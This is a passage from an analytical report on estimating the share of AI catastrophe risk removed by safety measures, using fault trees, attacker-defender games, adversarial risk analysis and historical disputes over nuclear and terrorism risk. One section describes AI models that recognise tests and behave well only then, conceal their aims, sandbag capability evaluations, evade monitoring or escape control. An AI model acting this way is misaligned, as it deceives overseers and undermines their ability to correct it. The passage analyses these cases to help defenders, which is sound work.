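Something similar can happen to supply screening in the example tree. Without screening, a serious misuse attempt succeeds 30% of the time, which is how often the model's safeguards fail. Screening halves this to 15%. Suppose attackers could steal the materials from a laboratory instead of ordering them, and theft works five times in six. They still need the model's help, so an attempt that relies on theft succeeds 0.3 × 5/6 = 25% of the time. Attackers would therefore switch from ordering the materials to stealing them if suppliers started screening.

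The misuse route then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, which raises the total risk with screening from 4.94% to 6.90%. Screening therefore cuts the risk by 12% instead of 37%. Perfect screening would cut it no further, because the attackers have already stopped ordering. If only half of the attackers could steal the materials, screening would cut the risk by 25%.

The model's safeguards do better because attackers need the model whether they order or steal, so they can't avoid the safeguards by switching. The safeguards' relative risk reduction rises from 58% to 62%. In general, a measure keeps its value against attackers who adapt if it covers every route, but may lose most of that value if it covers only one of several.

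### The dispute over terrorism risk

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to decide which terrorist threats to prepare for. Several methods for setting such priorities used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. The misuse route in the example tree contains the first two, with a 20% chance of a serious attempt and a 15% chance that an attempt gets past both measures.

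Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations among the three factors. Suppose a site's guards are alert on half of all days and careless on the rest, and an attack would succeed 20% of the time on alert days and 80% of the time on careless days. The average vulnerability is 50%, but attackers who wait for a careless day succeed 80% of the time. Cox also warned against assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents without modelling how they pursue their goals.

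In the same year, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the bioterrorism risk assessment that DHS had completed in 2006. The assessment covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree in which experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions, such as which target and pathogen to choose. The committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

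Five committee members explained the objection in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that before September 11, experts using this method would have assigned small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing planes as weapons. Multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is weaker than it looks, because any one detailed scenario has a low probability even in a sound analysis, and the risks of many scenarios add up. The more serious problem is that fixed probabilities don't show how terrorists would respond to a change in defences.

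DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review. It agreed that it should explore other models and had already budgeted for some. But it denied ignoring the terrorists' intelligence, since the analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed terrorists' aims and how they make decisions. It also criticised two of the committee's alternative models, in which terrorists always choose the attack with the worst expected consequences. DHS argued that even the US government, with its sophisticated models, could not always predict those consequences. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists themselves expect, which DHS said did not exist.

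In a 2010 article, Barry Ezell and four colleagues, including the manager of the DHS assessment, defended the use of event trees. They argued that all probabilities depend on the analyst's current knowledge, and that terrorism was not fundamentally different in this respect from natural hazards or engineered systems. Brown and Cox disagreed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Gerald Brown had served on the committee, so both sides were defending earlier work.

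Two of their examples concern attackers who learn the results of the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. One attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard, so he carries out the attack ranked third. Another attacker trusts the defender's estimates and tries whichever attack looks most likely to succeed. Whichever attack the experts ranked first will then happen, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

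### What the attacker may find out first

Brown and Cox's main example applies even if the analysis stays secret. An attacker will carry out one of two attacks and cares only about succeeding. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either one, if it succeeds, kills a million people when the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

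The best choice depends on what the attacker can find out before striking. If the attacker can learn for certain whether B would work, there is a 60% chance that B is chosen and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Their assumptions lead to these expected deaths:

| Attacker's research | Prepare heavily for B | Prepare lightly for both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 120,000 |
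| Reveals whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Reveals whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who assumes the attacker will choose B should prepare heavily for B, which is the right choice in the first row but the wrong one in the other two. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Here, that action is preparing lightly for both, because its worst-case loss is lower (144,000 against 342,000).

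They also say, incorrectly, that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks, because the attacker will give up if neither would work. This lowers the probability of an attack from 100% to 72%. But every attack now succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, and expected deaths are higher than with no research.

The example counts against using one fixed attack probability, but not against probabilities in general. Once the defender knows what the attacker can research, ordinary probability theory gives a 60% chance of attack B and a 40% chance of attack A. Ezell and colleagues could accept that calculation without giving up their principle. But they would still need to ask the experts about the attacker's research, and ask again whenever a new measure changed what was worth researching.

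Past records can mislead a defender too. Brown and Cox invented a history of successful attacks by two groups:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both groups | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier for both groups, and A looks easier in the bottom row only because elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If everyone then moved to B and each group kept its success rate there, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The example shows why a record of AI misuse that combines skilled and unskilled attackers could lead a defender to choose the wrong measure, though it doesn't explain why elite attackers had mostly chosen the attack at which they did worse.

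### What each side conceded

Ezell answered in a letter that the 2010 article had already identified the limitations of event trees for terrorism, that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on a realistic scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that a small example is enough to disprove a general claim, and that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. But they accepted that the usefulness of probabilistic risk assessment "depends on how it is done". In their first article, they had also granted that the usual method gives the right answer when the attacker's research couldn't change the choice of attack.

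The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, recommended using other models alongside event trees and conceded that perhaps none of its three alternatives would be sufficient alone. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework". That doesn't contradict Cox, since a function of three quantities need not be their product.

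Neither side's position rules out using a fault tree for AI misuse. An analyst can recalculate the attackers' choices for each set of measures being compared. The standard importance measures leave out this step, because they change the probability of one event and hold all the others fixed.

### Attacker-defender games

One way to recalculate the choices is to solve for the attacker's best response. The National Academies describe a game with three stages. The defender invests in a set of defences d, the attacker observes them and picks an attack a, and the defender limits the damage with a response m. The defender's problem is

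minimise over d, maximise over a, minimise over m: damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)

The first choice limits the options for the last. For instance, DHS can distribute a vaccine after an anthrax attack only if it bought the vaccine beforehand.

The two-route example has no third stage. If the defender can close only one route, closing the first leaves the attacker with a success rate of 25%, and closing the second leaves 30%. The defender should close the first, which gives the 17% cut we found above.

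Closing a route reduces risk more if the defender can keep secret which one is closed. Suppose the defender closes the first route with probability 6/11 and the second with probability 5/11, and attackers can't find out which. The first route then succeeds with probability 0.30 × 5/11 and the second with probability 0.25 × 6/11. Both equal 13.6%, so attackers gain nothing by choosing one route over the other. The risk falls from 30% to 13.6%, a 55% reduction, which is more than three times the reduction from a visible closure.

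In these games, the attacker usually wants to maximise exactly what the defender wants to minimise. The committee notes that if the attacker has some other aim, the defender will do better than the model predicts. Making this assumption is therefore cautious when estimating the total risk, but not always when estimating a measure's share. In the example tree, letting attackers switch to the better route lowered screening's share and raised the safeguards' share.

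### Adversarial risk analysis

Many games also rest on common knowledge, the assumption that each side knows the other's aims, beliefs and options. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides hide information. In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst advises only the defender and treats the attacker's choice as uncertain. The defender picks the defence d with the highest expected utility:

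expected utility of d = sum over attacks a of π(a) × [sum over outcomes s of p(s | d, a) × u(d, s)]

Here u(d, s) is how good outcome s is for the defender, including the cost of defence d, and p(s | d, a) is the probability of that outcome given defence d and attack a. The term π(a) is the probability the defender assigns to the attacker choosing a. If the attacker can see the defence, this becomes π(a | d).

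To estimate π(a), the defender models the attacker's decision. Because the attacker's aims and beliefs are unknown, the defender assigns a probability distribution to each, draws many possible attackers from these distributions, and finds each attacker's best attack. The estimate of π(a) is the proportion of these attackers who choose attack a.

In an invented example from Rios and Rios Insua, the US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on planes. An attempted hijacking succeeds 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without. The government values a period without a successful hijacking at 100, or 80 if it has paid for marshals, and a period with one at 10, or 0 if it has paid for marshals. With these values, marshals are worth having if the probability of an attempt, π(a), is above 31%. The government therefore only needs to estimate π(a) well enough to tell whether it is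 above or below 31%.

To apply the same approach to the two routes, suppose attackers can see which routes are open but misjudge each route's success rate by up to ten percentage points in either direction, with all errors equally likely. About 72% of them will choose the first route, and the average success rate is 28.6%. Closing the first route lowers it to 25%, a relative cut of 13%. Closing the second route raises it to 30%, because attackers who would have chosen that route by mistake now take the first.

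The defender may also be unsure what kind of attacker to expect. If an attacker is equally likely to be of this kind or to pick a route at random without noticing closures, closing the first route lowers the average success rate from 28.0% to 18.75%. That is a 33% cut, compared with 13% for the first kind of attacker alone and 55% for the second.

All this requires the analyst to describe the attackers' aims, resources and options, how likely they think each option is to succeed, and what they can observe. If the two sides act without seeing each other's choices, the analyst also needs to know what the attackers expect the defender to do. That depends on what they think the defender expects of them, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain of expectations until the information runs out, use a distribution that expresses ignorance at that point, and then check how much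 that distribution affects the answer.

In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011), Merrick and Parnell applied several methods to screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that estimating attackers' choices directly is a complex judgement, especially because attackers adapt to the defences. Adversarial risk analysis helps by dividing that judgement into smaller ones, but it doesn't supply the missing data, so DHS's objection about what terrorists expect still applies.

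For AI misuse, some of these questions may be easier to answer than others. People can often find out whether a model will help them by trying it, so an analyst might reasonably assume that attackers know a lot about the safeguards. They probably know much less about whether a weapon would work. This resembles the case where research reveals the prospects of one attack but not the other.

### Deterrence

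A measure is less effective than the tree suggests if attackers switch to another route, and more effective if they give up. Deterrence is irrelevant to the risk of a pump failing, but Brown and Cox argue that it matters in security. They say a defender may be able to reduce the number of attacks by revealing credible information about countermeasures.

In the example tree, the probability of a serious misuse attempt is 20% with or without screening. Suppose instead that screening deters some people, who expect suppliers to catch them, and that the probability of an attempt would be 30% without it. Without screening, the misuse route would then have a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and the total risk would be 10.8%. Screening would therefore cut the risk by 54%, not 37%.

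This is more than the 50% of dangerous orders that screening stops. The rule that a measure can't cut the risk by a larger fraction than its probability of working therefore holds only if the measure doesn't change the number of attempts. An advocate who claims a larger cut because of deterrence may be right, but should say how many attempts the measure deters. Evidence for that number will be hard to find, because people who decide not to attack rarely leave a record.

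Deterrence also conflicts with secrecy, because a measure deters only attackers who know about it, and determined attackers can use that knowledge to avoid it. A defender might publicise a measure that attackers face on every route but conceal which route is best protected.

### When the adversary may be the AI system

Touzet and colleagues describe threat modelling as risk modelling that usually includes an adversary who intends harm, such as a cybercriminal or terrorist. In a loss-of-control scenario, the adversary might be the AI model itself. Existing methods offer little help with this. Jackson and colleagues point out that the standard frameworks for cybersecurity risk were designed for human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and don't account for AI systems that attack on their own.

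A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Jackson and colleagues reported in 2026 that the workshop participants were concerned about this. Their concern is a reason to include the possibility in the tree, but it doesn't show how often a model with dangerous aims would behave this way.

Suppose the 40% failure rate for testing in the example comes from trials with models that didn't recognise the tests. If half of all models with dangerous aims recognise a test and always pass it, testing misses 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of them. The total risk then rises from 4.94% to 6.40%, and the relative risk reduction from testing falls from 37% to 19%.

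A model that recognises tests can also make other safety measures look more effective than they are. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tests, and after a new kind of safety training it misbehaves in only 2%. The training may have reduced misbehaviour by 80%. Or the model may have learned to recognise 80% of the tests and behave well in those, while still misbehaving in 10% of the rest. The score would then also be 2% (0.2 × 10%), but the training wouldn't have improved behaviour in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind would make the 2% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right.

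An analyst could try to apply adversarial risk analysis here, with the model as the attacker. The developer has some advantages over a government facing terrorists, because it can run the model many times and control much of the model's input. But the developer may know even less about the model's aims than the government knows about the terrorists' aims, and a model that conceals its aims could mislead anyone who tries to learn them from its behaviour.

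Red teaming, in which people play the adversary and try to defeat the defences, avoids some of this difficulty. The National Academies recommend it as a relatively inexpensive way to find what a defender has overlooked, but warn that it doesn't directly show how to divide money among defences. For that, an analyst can put the red team's success rate into the tree. If a team trying to avoid detection got past the monitoring 80% of the time instead of 50%, monitoring would cut the total risk by 11%, not 28%. Even 11% could be too high if the model were better at avoiding detection than the red team.

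## What can be said about failures nobody has listed?

A fault tree contains only the routes its authors thought of, just as a red team can try only the attacks its members think of. Every importance measure compares two totals calculated from the tree, and both omit the unlisted routes. "Screening cuts the risk by 37%" therefore means that it cuts the risk in the tree by 37%. An analyst can't name the unlisted failures but can work out how much they would change a safety measure's share.

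### Adding an unlisted route to the example

Suppose unlisted failures have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the example's ten years, whatever the four safety measures do. If they are independent of the two listed routes, the total risk is

1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 9.69%

instead of 4.94%. Without screening it would be 12.49%. The relative risk reduction from screening therefore falls from 37% to 22%, while the absolute reduction hardly moves. The other measures change in the same way:

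| Safety measure | Relative reduction, listed routes only | Relative reduction, unlisted route added | Points removed, listed routes only | Points removed, unlisted route added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | 58% | 40% | 6.86 | 6.52 |
| Supply screening | 37% | 22% | 2.94 | 2.79 |
| Testing before release | 37% | 22% | 2.91 | 2.76 |
| Monitoring in use | 28% | 16% | 1.94 | 1.84 |

In 5% of cases, an unlisted failure causes a catastrophe regardless of the measures, so each measure keeps exactly 95% of its absolute risk reduction and the ranking stays the same. The Shapley values shrink by the same proportion, so the safeguards still get 43% of the credit and screening 26%. But the Fussell-Vesely importance of screening drops from 0.60 to 0.29, because perfect screening would now leave a risk of 6.9% instead of 2%.

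Ignoring the missing route would make little difference to a funder who compares these measures by percentage points per dollar, but it could make a figure quoted as a percentage of the total risk badly wrong.

Unlisted failures also limit how large a risk reduction one can claim for a measure. A measure that does nothing about them can cut the total risk tenfold only if they make up at most a tenth of the original risk. A policy that pauses AI development could prevent many unlisted failures, so this limit doesn't rule out the tenfold cut that Christiano thought a very good scaling policy might achieve.

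### Measures that also work on unlisted routes

Supply screening protects against one kind of attack, but some measures are more general. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour and can help people notice a new kind of failure.

Suppose monitoring in the example stops half of the unlisted catastrophes, as it does on the loss-of-control route. Without monitoring, the unlisted route would then have a probability of 10%, and the total risk would be 16.2%. Monitoring would therefore cut the risk by 40%, about as much as the safeguards do, although it ranked last in the original tree.

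The tree can also lead a funder to choose the wrong project. A hypothetical plan for shutting down dangerous AI systems quickly would halve the probability of a catastrophe by any route. If only the listed routes exist, the plan would remove 2.5 percentage points of risk, and perfect supply screening would remove 2.9. Once the unlisted route is included, the plan would remove 4.8 points and perfect supply screening 2.8. The tree undervalues the plan because it omits the plan's effect on the unlisted route.

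This argument is easy to abuse, because an advocate can credit a favourite measure with stopping any number of unnamed disasters. A separate team could test the claim by planting faults that the monitoring staff have never seen. If the staff catch half of the familiar faults but only a tenth of the unfamiliar ones, the analyst should use the lower rate for unlisted failures.

### The Reactor Safety Study

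The best-documented dispute about an incomplete list concerns the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of American nuclear plants. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Thomas Wellock, officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. The study team had little data, but its executive summary presented the low probabilities with a confidence that hid the uncertainty. The press release put the chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

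After a congressman complained about the summary, the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They concluded that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated", and blamed thin data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study had found.

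The committee held that no fault tree can be mathematically complete. The important thing is for analysts to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the overall risk. The committee counted an omission as significant if it would at least double that risk.

The members disagreed about whether the study had passed this test. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Others argued that early signs of any important unlisted accident should have begun to appear in several hundred reactor-years of experience. They had seen none, except possibly a serious incident at the Browns Ferry plant. They concluded that unlisted accidents might add a small amount to the study's estimate or multiply it by a small factor, but would not raise it tenfold. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give such confidence for a system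 as complex as a nuclear plant.

AI analysts can't rely on operating experience as much as reactor analysts can. Reactors of one design run for decades, so a record without accidents is some evidence about the next year, but a year without accidents in one generation of AI models is much weaker evidence about a more capable generation.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It still allowed its staff to use the study's probabilities to compare alternative designs or requirements, provided they took the criticisms into account and did not base decisions mainly on the probabilities. This resembles the example, where adding the unlisted route changes the total a great deal but does not change the ranking. The comparison is reliable only if the designs cope equally well with unlisted accidents.

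Ten weeks later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Wellock credits the accident with saving the study's reputation, because the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk, and both played a part. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. So the tree had identified the right weaknesses, even though its total was in doubt.

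The accident is weaker evidence about whether the total was right. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, a Los Alamos analysis (WASH-1400 is the study's report number), found the accident consistent with the study's probability for such a release of radioactivity. But American commercial reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years. The chance of at least one such accident in that time is 63% if they happen once in 400 reactor-years on average, and still 10% if they happen once in 4,000, so one accident can't settle which rate is closer to the truth.

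Defenders of the study also disputed the committee's criticism of the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, written at the company Science Applications, argues that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. It also finds that the error bars were 13 times too small, which largely concedes the committee's point about them. *WASH-1400* (1981), which compares the study's predictions with operating experience, cites the Electric Power Research Institute's milder view that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly".

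If the average really was too high, pessimistic estimates for the listed accidents may have more than made up for the accidents left out. An incomplete tree therefore doesn't always underestimate the total. It can still get the shares wrong, because overestimating one listed route or omitting another distorts the proportions.

### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of about 1,000 within one organisation. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect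 to lose only one.

The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and two of them ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been 39%. If the chance had been 1 in 100,000, that probability would have been about one in a million.

Unlisted failures only partly explain such mistakes. Engineers already knew the seal that failed on Challenger was a concern because they had found damage to similar seals after earlier flights. Managers gave this listed failure far too low a probability, so a complete list would not have helped them. An analyst who widens the range for unlisted failures should check the listed ones just as carefully.

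### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general argument about very small probabilities. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has calculated that chance on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

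The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

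A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got the same scrutiny as those in top journals. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers is probably higher.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into three kinds: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model of the particular problem, and a mistake in the calculation. An omission from a fault tree is usually a flaw in the model. The paper's example is the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. The designers understood the relevant physics and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

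Finding a flaw in a risk analysis need not raise the estimated risk. An influential analysis put the risk that an American particle collider would destroy the Earth by producing a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have survived to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower, at under one in a trillion per year.

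Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, extra uncertainty can lower a probability as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. They also admit that their own paper may be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take such reports at face value, the weighted average would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

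With their illustrative values, which include a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, the correction would barely change the example's 4.94%, and they say the error term matters little when the estimate is already around 10%. But one in a thousand would be far too optimistic for a fault tree of AI catastrophe. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tree misses something major, and that the risk is 20% if it does. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 4.94% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%, close to the 9.7% we got by adding the unlisted route.

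The argument gets stronger as the listed measures improve. If the developer and suppliers halved the failure probabilities of all four measures, the listed routes would together contribute only 1.2%, but the total risk would still be 6.2%, and unlisted failures would account for about four fifths of it, up from about half. A developer who kept improving the same four measures could eventually calculate a risk of one in a million from the tree while the real risk was still about 5%.

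Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, since two arguments are less likely to both be flawed than one is to be flawed. For a fault tree, two teams could list routes without consulting each other. Suppose one team finds 20 routes, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20 routes, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all routes, there are 15 / 0.6 = 25 in total. The teams have found 23 different routes between them, so they have missed two.

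This estimate is probably too low, because the teams are likely to overlook the same things, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. It also counts the routes but not their probabilities, so the two missing routes could matter more than the other 23.

### The leak term

Modellers have a standard way to include causes they haven't listed. They add a leak term, λ, which is the probability that the top event happens even if none of the listed causes produces it. For an OR gate with inputs p₁ to pₙ:

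P = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With λ = 5%, this is the calculation we used for the unlisted route.

A leak can also be placed lower in the tree. Suppose attackers in the misuse route have a 5% chance of finding a way around both the safeguards and the suppliers. Arresting would-be attackers would reduce this leak, because it represents attacks, but would not change a leak at the top of the tree. The analyst therefore has to decide where to place a leak as well as how large to make it.

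In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI acknowledges that the leak term is important but sets it to zero for simplicity. Its method also favours familiar attacks, so it may miss new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a worm that uses AI. SaferAI thinks this may be justified because its models look only 12 months ahead, and new scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over that time. That justification would be much weaker for a ten-year tree like the example.

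Some causes missing from the risk models affect every route at once. SaferAI's results assume that tests measure an AI model's abilities accurately. If the AI deliberately performs badly on tests, or the testers don't try hard enough to bring out what it can do, all the risk models will underestimate the danger. SaferAI expects that if the risk models included this possibility explicitly, its probability would matter more than any other number in them.

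Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some scenarios. They consider such estimates useful for comparing interventions but less suitable for showing that a system is safe. An estimate of this kind is a lower bound only if the figures for the listed scenarios are not too high, and the dispute over the Reactor Safety Study shows how hard that is to establish.

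Under the same condition, the tree gives an upper bound on the relative risk reduction from a specific measure such as screening, because unlisted failures that screening doesn't affect can only lower its share. The tree gives no such bound for a general measure like monitoring, because counting unlisted failures may raise or lower its share.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who ran the independent-programs experiment with Knight, argues that an accident can arise from the way parts interact even when every part does what its designers intended. If she is right, the problem goes deeper than failures somebody could have added to the tree, because no list of component failures, however long, would include such an accident.

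In an invented case from the example, the testers approve a model on condition that the monitoring staff watch how it uses one tool. The monitoring staff see the approval and stop watching that tool. Both teams have followed their own procedures, and an audit of either would find nothing wrong, but nobody is checking the tool.

Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on this tradition. They argue that working backwards from a failure to a root cause leaves out feedback loops and diffuse influences, such as competitive pressure, the cost of safety features and an organisation's safety culture. They object to requiring every piece of safety research to show a direct link to a particular failure, because research can also reduce risk indirectly. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can develop new ways to fail while it is running, so a list that was complete when analysts wrote it may not stay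 complete.

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first agree which losses they want to prevent and which hazardous conditions could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, including the instructions each controller gives and the feedback each receives. For every instruction, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these things.

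For example, withholding the instruction to shut down a model is dangerous if the model is escaping control. The monitoring staff might withhold it because they believe the testers have already ruled out an escape. The analysts would see from the diagram that the staff never receive the conditions attached to the testers' approval. Passing on those conditions would fix this without either team having to become more reliable at its own job.

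Koessler and Schuett did not recommend fault trees to AI companies, but they did recommend STPA, among other techniques. However, STPA doesn't provide the shares of risk reduction that someone dividing a budget needs. It produces a list of dangerous situations and requirements for preventing them, without probabilities, so it can't show whether screening removes 37% of the risk or 3%.

Leveson's objection also applies less to a carefully drawn fault tree than to a simple list of broken parts. Once someone has noticed the misunderstanding between the two teams, an analyst can add it as a basic event that defeats testing and monitoring together. Analysts can also represent a better safety culture by changing the failure probabilities of several measures. Feedback loops are harder to include, as we saw when comparing trees with networks. STPA can therefore help analysts find dangerous interactions,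 and a fault tree can help them estimate how much those interactions matter, but neither method guarantees that they have found them all.

### Reporting a share when the list is incomplete

An analyst can report a measure's share as a share of the modelled risk, then show how it would change over a stated range for unlisted failures. For supply screening, assuming that it does nothing about them:

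| Probability of catastrophe from unlisted failures | Total risk with screening | Relative reduction from screening | Points removed by screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 37% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 33% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 9.7% | 22% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 24.0% | 9% | 2.4 |

The range will depend largely on judgement, but evidence can narrow it. Analysts can collect near misses and count how many fit none of the listed routes, much as some members of the Lewis committee looked for early signs of unlisted reactor accidents. If a quarter of the near misses fit no listed route, and listed and unlisted near misses are equally likely to turn into catastrophes, unlisted failures would add about 1.7 percentage points to the 5% from the two listed routes.

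Finding no near misses with unlisted causes would be reassuring only if the sample were large enough. If 10% of near misses had unlisted causes, there would still be a 4% chance that none of the first 30 did. Near misses may also differ in kind from catastrophes, especially if an AI system hides its intentions until it can succeed.

Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample buffer for risks that nobody can foresee. This is sensible when deciding whether the total risk is acceptable. But when estimating shares, a deliberately high buffer is as misleading as a buffer of zero, because it makes every specific measure look less useful than it is. Showing the shares across the whole range of buffer sizes avoids both mistakes.

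The analyst also has to state what effect a general measure, such as monitoring, is assumed to have on unlisted failures. If these failures have a 5% probability with monitoring in place, monitoring cuts the total risk by 16% if it has no effect on them and by 40% if it prevents half of them. The tree's figure of 28% is correct only for the risk the tree contains.
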